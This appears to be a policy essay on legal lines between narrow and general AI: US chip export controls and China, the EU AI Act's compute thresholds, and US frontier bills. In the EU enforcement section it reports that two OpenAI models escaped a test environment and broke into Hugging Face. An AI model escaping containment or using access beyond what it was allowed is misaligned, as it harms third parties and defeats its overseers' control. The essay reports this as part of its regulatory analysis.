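The Federal Register text caps shipments of a product to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States and requires buyers to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* also lists a 25% tariff and third-party testing as conditions for sellers.

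In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible. The H200 policy more or less restored the older approach, since Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, was already on sale elsewhere. The control list kept its threshold of 4,800, so anyone reading only the list would have thought that the limit hadn't changed.

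China didn't take up the offer. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese customs told to block H200 imports, report claims* relays a Reuters report that customs officers had orders to turn the chips away. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) reports that by May 2026 about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, had American approval to buy the chips, but none had shipped. So a shortage of Nvidia chips in China since the summer of 2025 is partly Beijing's choice and can't be attributed entirely to American rules.

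Congress may take some of these decisions away from the administration. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, which describes the three:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips of Blackwell's calibre to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access to such chips, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
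- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, including those of the Dutch company ASML.

None of this was law on 4 December, and Congress had not yet released the final text of the defence bill. The 30-day window resembles the waiting period that the 1997 computer act imposed on the President. That waiting period delayed increases in the MTOPS limit but never stopped one.

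### What Chinese developers did with legal chips

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800 chips. The final run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. V3 came close to the best American models of the time on many tests, though some observers doubted DeepSeek's low training costs.

To work around the H800's slow communication, DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip (15%) to manage traffic between chips, and designed the model so that no fragment of text had to travel to more than four servers. The true penalty was smaller than 15%, since an H100 would also have spent some of its capacity on traffic. The 2022 rule had therefore caused a modest slowdown, which good programmers could mostly remove. By the time V3 appeared, the H800 had been under export controls for over a year, but the revised rule didn't affect chips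 already in Chinese data centres.

DeepSeek's own statements support the view that the export rules have held it back. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. When DeepSeek published V3.2 in December 2025, it wrote that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less computation. The company has no obvious reason to make American policy look effective, but it may find a chip shortage a convenient explanation for trailing its competitors.

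Outside estimates suggest that China is far behind the United States in AI computing power and chip production. Epoch AI, a research group, found in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its database of AI supercomputers and China had 15%. The database covers only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers, and Chinese companies have grown more secretive about theirs. Nvidia sells millions of AI chips a year. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year.

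The gap has also pushed Chinese developers towards domestic suppliers. Blockport's *Nvidia H200 Licenses Approved but Shipments Blocked by China* reports that DeepSeek adapted V4, its April 2026 model, to train and run on Huawei chips, and that China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from over 20% to about 5%. If Huawei's production catches up, American limits on Nvidia's exports will matter much less.

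The controls seem to have made Chinese AI slower and more expensive to develop, but they don't seem to have kept any particular ability out of reach for long. Slowing development may be enough for a policy meant to preserve a lead, but not for one meant to ban a technology.

### Renting chips abroad

An export rule applies when a chip crosses a border or changes hands. A Chinese developer could avoid it by renting a chip over the internet from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. Renting was legal in many cases where buying the same chip would have needed a licence. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for a bill to close this gap, but the bureau acted first.

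Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under an arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, summed across all the chips involved. That equals about 757 of Nvidia's H100s, or 333 of its B200s at roughly 36,000 TPP each. Sites count as one if their owner has linked them to work as a unified whole. The control also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after buying the chips, and data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. The bureau also began requiring licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers there would pass the chips on.

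This limit applies to the whole cluster instead of each chip, which fixes the main flaw in the supercomputer rules. But it caps only the cluster's speed, not the total computing used in training. With 757 H800s, just under the threshold, DeepSeek's final V3 run would have taken about five months instead of two. The leading models of 2026 need far more computing than V3 did, so the limit constrains anyone trying to match them.

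A rule covering rented computing power is harder to apply and check than one based on total processing performance (TPP) alone. Two lawyers could disagree about whether two data centres with a fast connection form a unified whole, or whether a seller knew what its customer's customers would do. An inspector can count chips because they stay in one place, but can identify a renter only by the name on a contract, and a Chinese company can rent through a subsidiary or a friendly intermediary. Data-centre owners hold the billing records and usage logs that could reveal this, so enforcement depends largely on their cooperation. The inspectors of the 1990s similarly had to rely on foreign laboratories.

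The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), calls the hardware "super intelligence (SI) chips". The same chips are also used to forecast the weather and recommend videos. Anyone drafting a ban on superintelligence will have to define the word carefully, because a government agency now uses it for ordinary data-centre equipment.

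### Smuggling

Other buyers break the law. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules. Senators also questioned him about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

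Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. At the time of that study, the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export rules, had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced a case in which a network had handled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, and its workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

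Tracking technology could help enforce export rules. Nvidia announced in late November 2026 that cloud companies outside the United States would have to install software that lets the government audit where their chips are. A chip can estimate its location by timing messages to computers in known places, since no signal travels faster than light. This would show that a chip had moved from Singapore to Shenzhen if its owner kept it connected, but it wouldn't show what the chip was computing.

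### One supplier, thousands of buyers

Chip limits are much easier to enforce at the factory today than computer limits were in the 1990s, because officials can reach most of the market through a handful of companies. The Clinton administration had to control computers from many manufacturers, who built them from parts that anyone could buy. By contrast, a single letter to Nvidia immediately stopped exports of its H20 chip, and TSMC can refuse to make a chip for a designer it doesn't trust. Few companies could replace either one, because making advanced chips takes machines that only ASML sells.

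That advantage fades after the first sale. AI chips quickly sell in numbers that Goodman and colleagues would have thought too large to track. They reach users through server makers, distributors and cloud companies in dozens of countries, and can be diverted at any of these points. An outsider can easily verify a chip's TPP and can verify its location with some effort, but can hardly verify how it is used.

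Nvidia has designed products to fall just within the limit, as computer makers did in the 1990s, but it has done so faster. The A800 appeared within weeks of the first rule and the RTX 4090D within three months of the second. The bureau took a year to respond to the A800 and about a year and a half to respond to the H20. These delays could have been longer, but a 2018 law lets the bureau put a control into force without first publishing a proposal. In 2023 it argued that six months' notice would only have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. When it issued that year's revision, officials expected to update the rule at least annually, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

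Officials have used their power to revise the rules quickly both to tighten and to loosen them. They closed gaps in 2023 and in November 2026, and in between they allowed sales of the H20 and the H200, for reasons that had more to do with trade and diplomacy than with the chips' capabilities. The licence threshold of 4,800 has not changed in four years, while MTOPS limits seldom lasted two. Over the same four years, American policy on selling China a chip at three times that threshold went from near-certain refusal to approval for about ten companies, and Congress is now considering an 18-month ban on the next generation of chips.

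## The EU AI Act's line around general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the main current law that separates general AI models from narrow ones. It classifies trained models, whereas chip rules control hardware, and it imposes duties on providers of general models but doesn't ban the models. A *provider* is roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also test for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A company that misjudges which side of the line its model falls on risks a fine or an order to withdraw the model, but not prison, so lawmakers could leave the line less precise than a criminal ban would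 require.

### Article 3(63), phrase by phrase

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model begins with "an AI model", including one trained on a lot of data "using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervised training, a model learns by predicting hidden parts of its data, such as the next word of a web page, so nobody has to label examples by hand. The word "including" makes self-supervision only an example, so a model trained another way can still qualify. Developers therefore can't escape the definition by switching techniques, the way seed producers did.

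The model must also display "significant generality", which the Act never defines. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, give a little guidance. Recital 97 mostly repeats the article, but under Recital 98 a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the values that training adjusts) and its developer trained it by self-supervision on a large amount of data. Read literally, that includes some narrow models. ESM3, a 2024 protein model from EvolutionaryScale, has 98 billion parameters and learned by filling in hidden parts of billions of proteins, so it fits the recital's description even though it works only with proteins.

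The definition depends mostly on the next phrase, "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Lawyers could argue over nearly every word. For example, translating from French and translating from German could count as one task or two. The phrase also includes no comparison with people, so a mediocre chatbot qualifies. The European line is therefore far below the level of capability that worries supporters of a ban on superintelligence.

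A model can qualify as general-purpose "regardless of the way" its provider places it on the market. This wording avoids the weakness in the chip rules' "designed or marketed" test, because a general model remains general-purpose even if its provider markets it for a narrow use.

Developers must also be able to build the model into "a variety of downstream systems or applications". This requirement excludes very little, since even a speech transcriber, which does only one job, can go into phones, cars and hospital software.

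Finally, the definition leaves out models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before release. This exception is sensible in a law about products, but in a ban on development it would permit most of what the ban was meant to stop. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) narrow the exception somewhat. A model that a company keeps to itself still counts as on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

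### A number for generality

The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules and explains in its guidelines how it interprets them. Under its "indicative criterion", a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose this criterion after considering a list of required tasks and capabilities and deciding that nobody could write a precise one.

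The Commission gives a reason for each part of its criterion. Training compute combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number, which a small company can estimate without a laboratory. Language is on the list because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission thinks no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality. The definition therefore excludes a model that meets the criterion but "exceptionally" isn't general, and includes a general model that doesn't meet it.

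A common estimate for language models is six operations per parameter for each token, the word fragment that a model reads:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A developer must train a one-billion-parameter model on about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP. Some developers of small models now use that much data, but in 2023 Meta trained the smallest version of its Llama 2 chatbot model, with seven billion parameters, on two trillion tokens. This took 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the threshold. Anyone who used the model briefly would have called it general, and Recital 98 also points to a general model, but the Commission's criterion points to a narrow one.

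The draft guidelines would have covered it, because they set the figure at 10^22. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, describes the draft criterion as a rebuttable presumption, which is stronger than an indication. In a footnote, the Commission explained that it raised the figure tenfold because several of its reference models below 10^23 came from universities and research non-profits, and it considered such models unrepresentative of those the Act should cover. The final list has eight models, which took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The Commission therefore chose a number within the range of the day's small commercial models, much as American officials took their chip limits from the A100. It did not find that generality begins at 10^23.

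### Eight large models that stay outside

The guidelines apply the criterion to ten imaginary models. Two are easy. A model that learned from a broad range of internet text with 10^24 FLOP is probably general-purpose, and a text model with 10^22 FLOP that can't do many tasks is not. The other eight all used 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold, and the Commission would leave every one of them outside if its abilities are as narrow as its training:

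| What the developer trained the model to do | Output that the Commission considers | What the criterion indicates | What keeps the model outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe speech | Text | General | Narrow task |
| Read text aloud | Speech | General | Narrow task |
| Increase the resolution of images | Images | General | Narrow task |
| Fill in damaged images | Images | General | Narrow task |
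| Write music from prompts and lyrics | Speech, as sung words | General | Narrow task |
| Make sound effects | Speech of poor quality | General | Narrow task |
| Play chess or video games | None on the list | Not general | Output, confirmed by narrow task |
| Model weather or physical systems | None on the list | Not general | Output, confirmed by narrow task |

The criterion gives the wrong answer in six of the eight cases, and the Commission's judgement corrects it. The outcomes depend on a clause that recurs throughout the examples, "if the model can only competently perform a narrow set of tasks", and not on the compute figure. The Commission assumes in each case that the model is narrow, but never explains how to determine this or how many tasks a model can perform before it stops being narrow. OpenAI's Whisper transcribes dozens of languages, identifies the language being spoken and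 translates speech into English, and most people would still call it narrow. If the next version also summarized recordings and answered questions about them, competent lawyers could easily disagree about whether it was still narrow.

The criterion is also open to disagreement. It lists *text-to-image* generation, but a model that sharpens photographs needs no text. The Commission nevertheless treats the upscaling and repair models as meeting the criterion because they "can generate images". This doesn't change the result, since both models are narrow anyway. But developers will have trouble following the criterion's wording if the regulator's own examples don't quite follow it.

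The list of outputs could also miss important general models, such as one that controls a robot and can cook, clean and repair a bicycle. This model does many distinct tasks but produces only movements, so it doesn't meet the indicative criterion for generality. The Commission could still include it as an exception, but the developer couldn't predict that from the threshold.

Critics mainly object to this reliance on judgement. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), by lawyers at DLA Piper, points out that "significant generality" is still undefined, so companies must assess their models' capabilities closely. The lawyers think the vagueness is probably deliberate, to leave room for new technology. The guidelines are also not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

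The Commission's combination of a compute threshold and judgement about a model's generality works reasonably well. The threshold alone would make it regulate speech transcribers as if they were chatbots, and every small developer would have to argue its case from scratch if the Commission relied only on judgement. Using both settles the common case easily, because a company planning a large chatbot can see from its own plans that the rules will apply. The definition is weakest for large specialized models that produce language, because their developers can calculate the compute in advance but can only forecast how many other things the model will be able to do. Anyone trying to disguise a general model as a narrow one would present it as one of these.

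### When a customer's changes create a new provider

Companies often adapt one another's models, and the Act doesn't say when the adapter takes on a provider's duties. The European Commission considers that this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is again a compute threshold, met when the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

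By the formula above, training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a company adapting it would become a provider once it used about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP doing so. That is 13 times what Meta used to train the small Llama 2. If the company can't find or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. The Commission made the limit relative because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more computing than training a small one, so a fixed limit would have treated the two unequally.

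The European Commission admits that few modifications currently use a third of the original model's training compute, the threshold at which whoever modifies a model takes on a provider's obligations. This suits a law about documentation, because thousands of small firms can adapt models without filing anything. But compute is a poor guide to how much a modification changes the risk. Researchers have removed the safety training from openly published models for a few hundred dollars, a tiny fraction of what the models cost to train. A ban that used the one-third rule would miss nearly all the changes customers make to a model after its release.

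Under the guidelines, the original developer never creates a new model by training its model further. That training is part of the same model's "lifecycle", which starts with the main training run and continues through release and use.

### The 10^25 presumption

General-purpose models enter a stricter class, "with systemic risk", if they have "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. A narrow model can't enter the class at any size. The Act thus uses both scales that Morris and colleagues separated, first generality and then performance. A protein model falls under neither set of duties, however superhuman its performance.

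Providers calculate their own training compute. They must include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which is training examples written by another model. If a provider generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. It can leave out failed experiments, safety tests and the training of a larger model from which the new one learned. A small model can therefore acquire some of a large model's abilities without the large model's training compute counting toward its total. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a provider could in good faith report 7.7 × 10^24 operations for a run that used 10^25.

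A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Developers reserve their chips long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before the main training run starts. This part of the Act comes closest to passing the definability test, because two engineers with the same training plan should get roughly the same estimate.

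Under Article 52 the provider can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. Suppose a company trains an inefficient model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and expects it to perform worse than the leading models. It would submit actual or forecast benchmark results, along with details such as the model's size, data and training methods. The burden of proof is on the company, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't argue that its safeguards make a powerful model harmless, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of meeting the duties. If the company succeeds, it must go back to the Commission when the facts change substantially.

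The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It applies criteria in an annex to the Act, including the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. DeepSeek's V3, which nearly matched its American rivals with about a third of the threshold compute, shows why lawmakers wanted this power. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

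Designation can cover models that the compute threshold misses, but it also means that a developer below 10^25 floating-point operations can't be sure of staying outside the rules. That uncertainty is reasonable when the rules impose a duty to assess risks. A criminal ban could hardly work this way, because the official finding would come after the company had built the forbidden model.

### A threshold that can move but hasn't

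The 10^23 figure is only in the guidelines, which the Commission can amend or withdraw at any time. The 10^25 figure is in the Act itself, but Article 51(3) lets the Commission change it, or add benchmarks, by *delegated act*. This is a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within a few months. The change requires no new law, and a single government can't veto it, whereas it could under the Wassenaar Arrangement.

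The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission must adjust the threshold when technology requires it. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model above 10^25. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 such models, and training runs have kept growing. Yet a survey from August 2026 still gives the threshold as 10^25, although lawmakers had amended other parts of the Act earlier that year.

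The definition behind the 10^25 threshold can also change without an amendment. The Commission judges "the most advanced models" relative to the other models available, so the standard rises whenever a laboratory releases something better. More of the models above the threshold then fall short of the most advanced, and their providers can use that to argue that they should not be covered. This standard is fairly stable for regulating whoever is currently in the lead, but in a ban it would, like the one-year rule in *Frontier AI Auditing*, let a dangerous model become legal once newer models had overtaken it.

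### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models began in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, test models, order a company to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

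The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions. By then the office had reason to ask, because OpenAI had confirmed in July that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

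The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked about the number of incidents, where the EU was affected and what the companies changed afterwards, according to a spokesperson cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open before the end of the month.

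Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The exception for research and development is an obvious point of dispute, since OpenAI's models escaped during testing. If the exception applied, a model could do real damage outside the laboratory before it legally counted as a general-purpose model.

All of this has tested whether an outsider can check what a provider reports. It has not tested the line between narrow and general AI, because nobody doubts that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are general. The office is badly short of people to do this checking. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Supporters of an open letter that Uuk summarizes, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell,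 argue that the strictest duties rest on companies' own declarations, and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. The office has the legal right to ask for records and run its own tests, which is more than the supercomputer inspectors had in China. Checking for generality should also be easier than checking for hidden uses, since an inspector with access to a model can give it unrelated tasks. Working out how much computing went into the model is much harder without the developer's logs.

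### Korea's limit and the rest of the survey

South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European figure. The model must also use the most advanced technology and be able to affect people's lives, safety or basic rights on a large scale. Korean officials acknowledged at the start that no existing model met all these conditions, so the threshold has not been tested. The higher threshold spares more companies than the European one does, including all of Korea's own.

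The two laws also use different criteria. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares legal definitions in nineteen countries and the EU, leaving out the United States and China. It checks each definition for six features, such as large scale, training on unlabelled data and the ability to perform a variety of tasks. Korea's definitions include four of the six, but not the ability to perform a variety of tasks. They require AI to be large, advanced and consequential but not general, so a narrow model that met those requirements could in principle qualify.

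Most of the other definitions don't capture generality either. Of the 52 that Schwab and colleagues found, just over two thirds don't mention the ability to do a variety of tasks. Many define "generative AI" by the content it produces, so they cover a program that only draws cartoons. Only the EU and Korea add a capability threshold and a power to designate, while every other jurisdiction with a definition relies on a written description, a type of output or both.

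The EU is the only jurisdiction whose definitions include all six features. The survey acknowledges that this result is partly circular, because its framework drew on the AI Act. Circularity is a weaker explanation for its other finding, that governments have been more willing to define general-purpose AI in documents that aren't legally binding. Nearly half of the strategies and non-binding guidance define it or something like it, compared with five of the twenty binding instruments.

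The prohibitions in the survey restrict what people do with AI nearly four times as often as they restrict what a system can do, so most of them avoid the problem of separating narrow from general AI. A ban on general AI would restrict what a system can do, and in most of these countries its drafters would have no binding definition to start from.

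## Training-compute thresholds and how fast they lose their meaning

American lawmakers have mostly relied on a training-compute threshold instead of defining generality in detail. Under California law, a general-purpose model is a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations, and several bills in Congress use the same figure. These laws require developers to publish and report information, but they don't forbid any model. Still, anyone drafting an American ban with a compute limit would probably start from 10^26.

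### Where 10^26 came from

In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told companies to notify the government of any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition. GPT-4, then the strongest public model, had probably taken about 2 × 10^25, so the limit was about five times the largest known training run and covered nothing already on sale. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the limit was 10^23, a thousandth as high.

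President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Four weeks later xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimated to be the first model above 10^26, so no publicly known model reached the federal limit while it was in force.

After the veto of S.B. 1047, states kept its 10^26 training-compute threshold. Their new bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, according to a comparison by the Carnegie Endowment (2025). California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies the threshold to "foundation models", which the codified text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, defines as models trained on broad data, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists Illinois among the states that have enacted frontier AI laws. The Great American AI Act, a 2026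 federal draft, largely followed the states' definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Two earlier bills in Congress set similar compute thresholds. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if they were either general-purpose or designed for biology, chemistry, nuclear or cyber work. The second category was meant to catch dangerous narrow models, but the protein model ESM3 took only about 10^24 operations to train, a hundredth of the limit. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the AI Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 used compute alone to define which models it covered.

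### The frontier bills of December 2026

Three serious frontier AI bills were before Congress in early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has the most detailed definition. Its July 2026 text copies California's three-part description of a foundation model and adds the 10^26 limit, which covers compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two original sponsors, has since revised it so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws.

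The sponsors' announcements for the other two bills are much vaguer about coverage. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. His press release, carried by Targeted News Service, says the bill concerns "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, applies it to "frontier artificial intelligence" and gives no size. Engineers couldn't use either phrase to classify a borderline model from its training plan, so both bills need a more exact definition in the statute or in regulations.

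The laws and bills that do give a number differ in how anyone could change it:

| Law or bill | Compute limit | How the limit can change |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological-sequence models | The Commerce Department could replace it |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024 bill) | 10^26 | The Commerce Secretary recommends changes to Congress at least every two years |
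| SB 53 (California, 2025) | 10^26 | A state department recommends changes each year; the legislature decides |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025 bill) | 10^26 | The Energy Secretary proposes; Congress must approve by joint resolution |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | 10^26 | A Commerce official can raise it by regulation |

The FRONTIER Act, in the last row, is oddly drafted. It tells the official to set the limit so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in "algorithmic and hardware efficiency", but it only lets the official raise the limit. If better methods made models at 3 × 10^25 dangerous, the official would have to explain that in a published review but could not lower the limit to cover them.

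### Why lawmakers count operations

A developer can estimate training compute from its plans, before there is any model to test. An engineer can check the estimate against the number of chips and the length of the run.

The limit is also too expensive for hobbyists and university laboratories to come near by accident. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second and typically achieves perhaps 40% of that in training. At this rate, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which cost roughly $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour.

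Within a family of models built the same way, training with more compute has reliably improved predictions and usually improved results on exams and programming tasks.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for such limits in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They called training compute the most suitable metric then available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny, because it can be measured early and outsiders can verify it. They also said regulators should use a threshold as a first filter that triggers notification and testing, and should not rely on it alone to decide what a developer must do about the risk. Supporters of compute limits sometimes leave out this condition.

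Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, took the opposite side in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She considered compute limits as governments had written them "shortsighted" and likely to fail.

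*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the same year by the Institute for Law and AI, focuses more on who should set the threshold. It suggests that Congress could put a basic definition in the statute and let an agency issue and update a more technical one. An agency could update its definition faster than Congress could amend the statute, though agencies normally have to publish a proposal and consider comments first, and courts now defer to them less than they used to.

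Two years later, Heim and Koessler's filter looks like a reasonable tool for deciding which companies must write safety reports. Hooker's objection is much more damaging to a ban, because under a ban the compute threshold would determine whether a system is permitted. The strength of the objection depends on how quickly a given ability can be reached with training compute below the threshold.

### Better algorithms

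Researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation, through better data, network designs and training settings. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured the effect in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by comparing how well models predicted the next word of standard texts with how much compute their training took. Using over two hundred results from 2012 to 2023, they estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a fall of nearly threefold a year. The halving time could plausibly be anywhere from five to fourteen months.

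Training Falcon 180B, released in September 2023, took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, based on its 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion training tokens. Seven months later, Meta released Llama 3 8B, which Hooker describes as easily outperforming Falcon. Training Llama took about 7 × 10^23 operations, roughly a fifth as many. Falcon wasn't especially efficient for its day, so this comparison exaggerates how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance usually falls.

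In a later study, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues retrained small models with and without the main inventions of the period and could explain only a small part of the measured gain. Most of the rest came from changes that help more as models get larger, above all the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots. The researchers concluded that progress at small scale has been far slower than people had assumed. If that holds, the compute needed for a given ability may fall more slowly once it is already low, which would make a ban easier to keep in place.

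### Distillation from larger models

In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large model's worked answers to many problems. This usually takes far less computing than developing the same skills from scratch.

In January 2025, DeepSeek published a comparison of two ways to further train Qwen 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The version trained further with reinforcement learning alone solved 47% of the problems from a hard American high-school mathematics contest. The version trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by DeepSeek's larger R1 model, solved 72.6%. Even if each example were 10,000 tokens long, two passes through them would take about 3 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of what Alibaba used to train the original model.

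Under the FRONTIER Act's definition, a model's compute total includes its original training and later modifications. Neither that definition nor the EU's rules mention the larger model from which a model may have been distilled. A company could therefore distil a model that took 10^27 operations into one that took 10^25 and keep the second below the limit. The New York legislature addressed this problem in the RAISE Act as passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled version cost more than $5 million, though DeepSeek's distillation would have cost a tiny fraction of that.

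A company can distil a larger model it doesn't own by collecting the model's answers through an ordinary customer account. In July 2026 Adam Schiff's office (2026) announced a bipartisan bill to let AI companies share information about such "distillation attacks" by foreign adversaries. Distillation can get round a ban only if somebody has already built the large model, which would not happen if every country enforced the ban. But if one country or company broke it, everyone else could follow cheaply.

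### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Until 2024, developers put nearly all their compute into *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict text. They now add a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct answers. DeepSeek turned its V3 model into R1 this way. It reports that this took about 147,000 chip-hours, or 5% of what V3 had needed, and that the score on the mathematics contest rose from 39% to 80%. The training compute for V3 and R1 together was only about a thirtieth of 10^26 operations.

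California and the FRONTIER Act both count compute used for reinforcement learning, which was sensible because some developers have since made it a large part of the total. But reinforcement learning also makes total training compute a weaker guide to a model's capability. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. If so, a limit set between the two totals would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5, although GPT-5 was clearly the stronger model.

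Developers can also spend more computing after training. *Reasoning models*, which write out their working before they answer, can try a question many times and choose the best attempt. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% of a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing per puzzle. The model's training total was the same in both cases, so a training limit would have applied equally to both.

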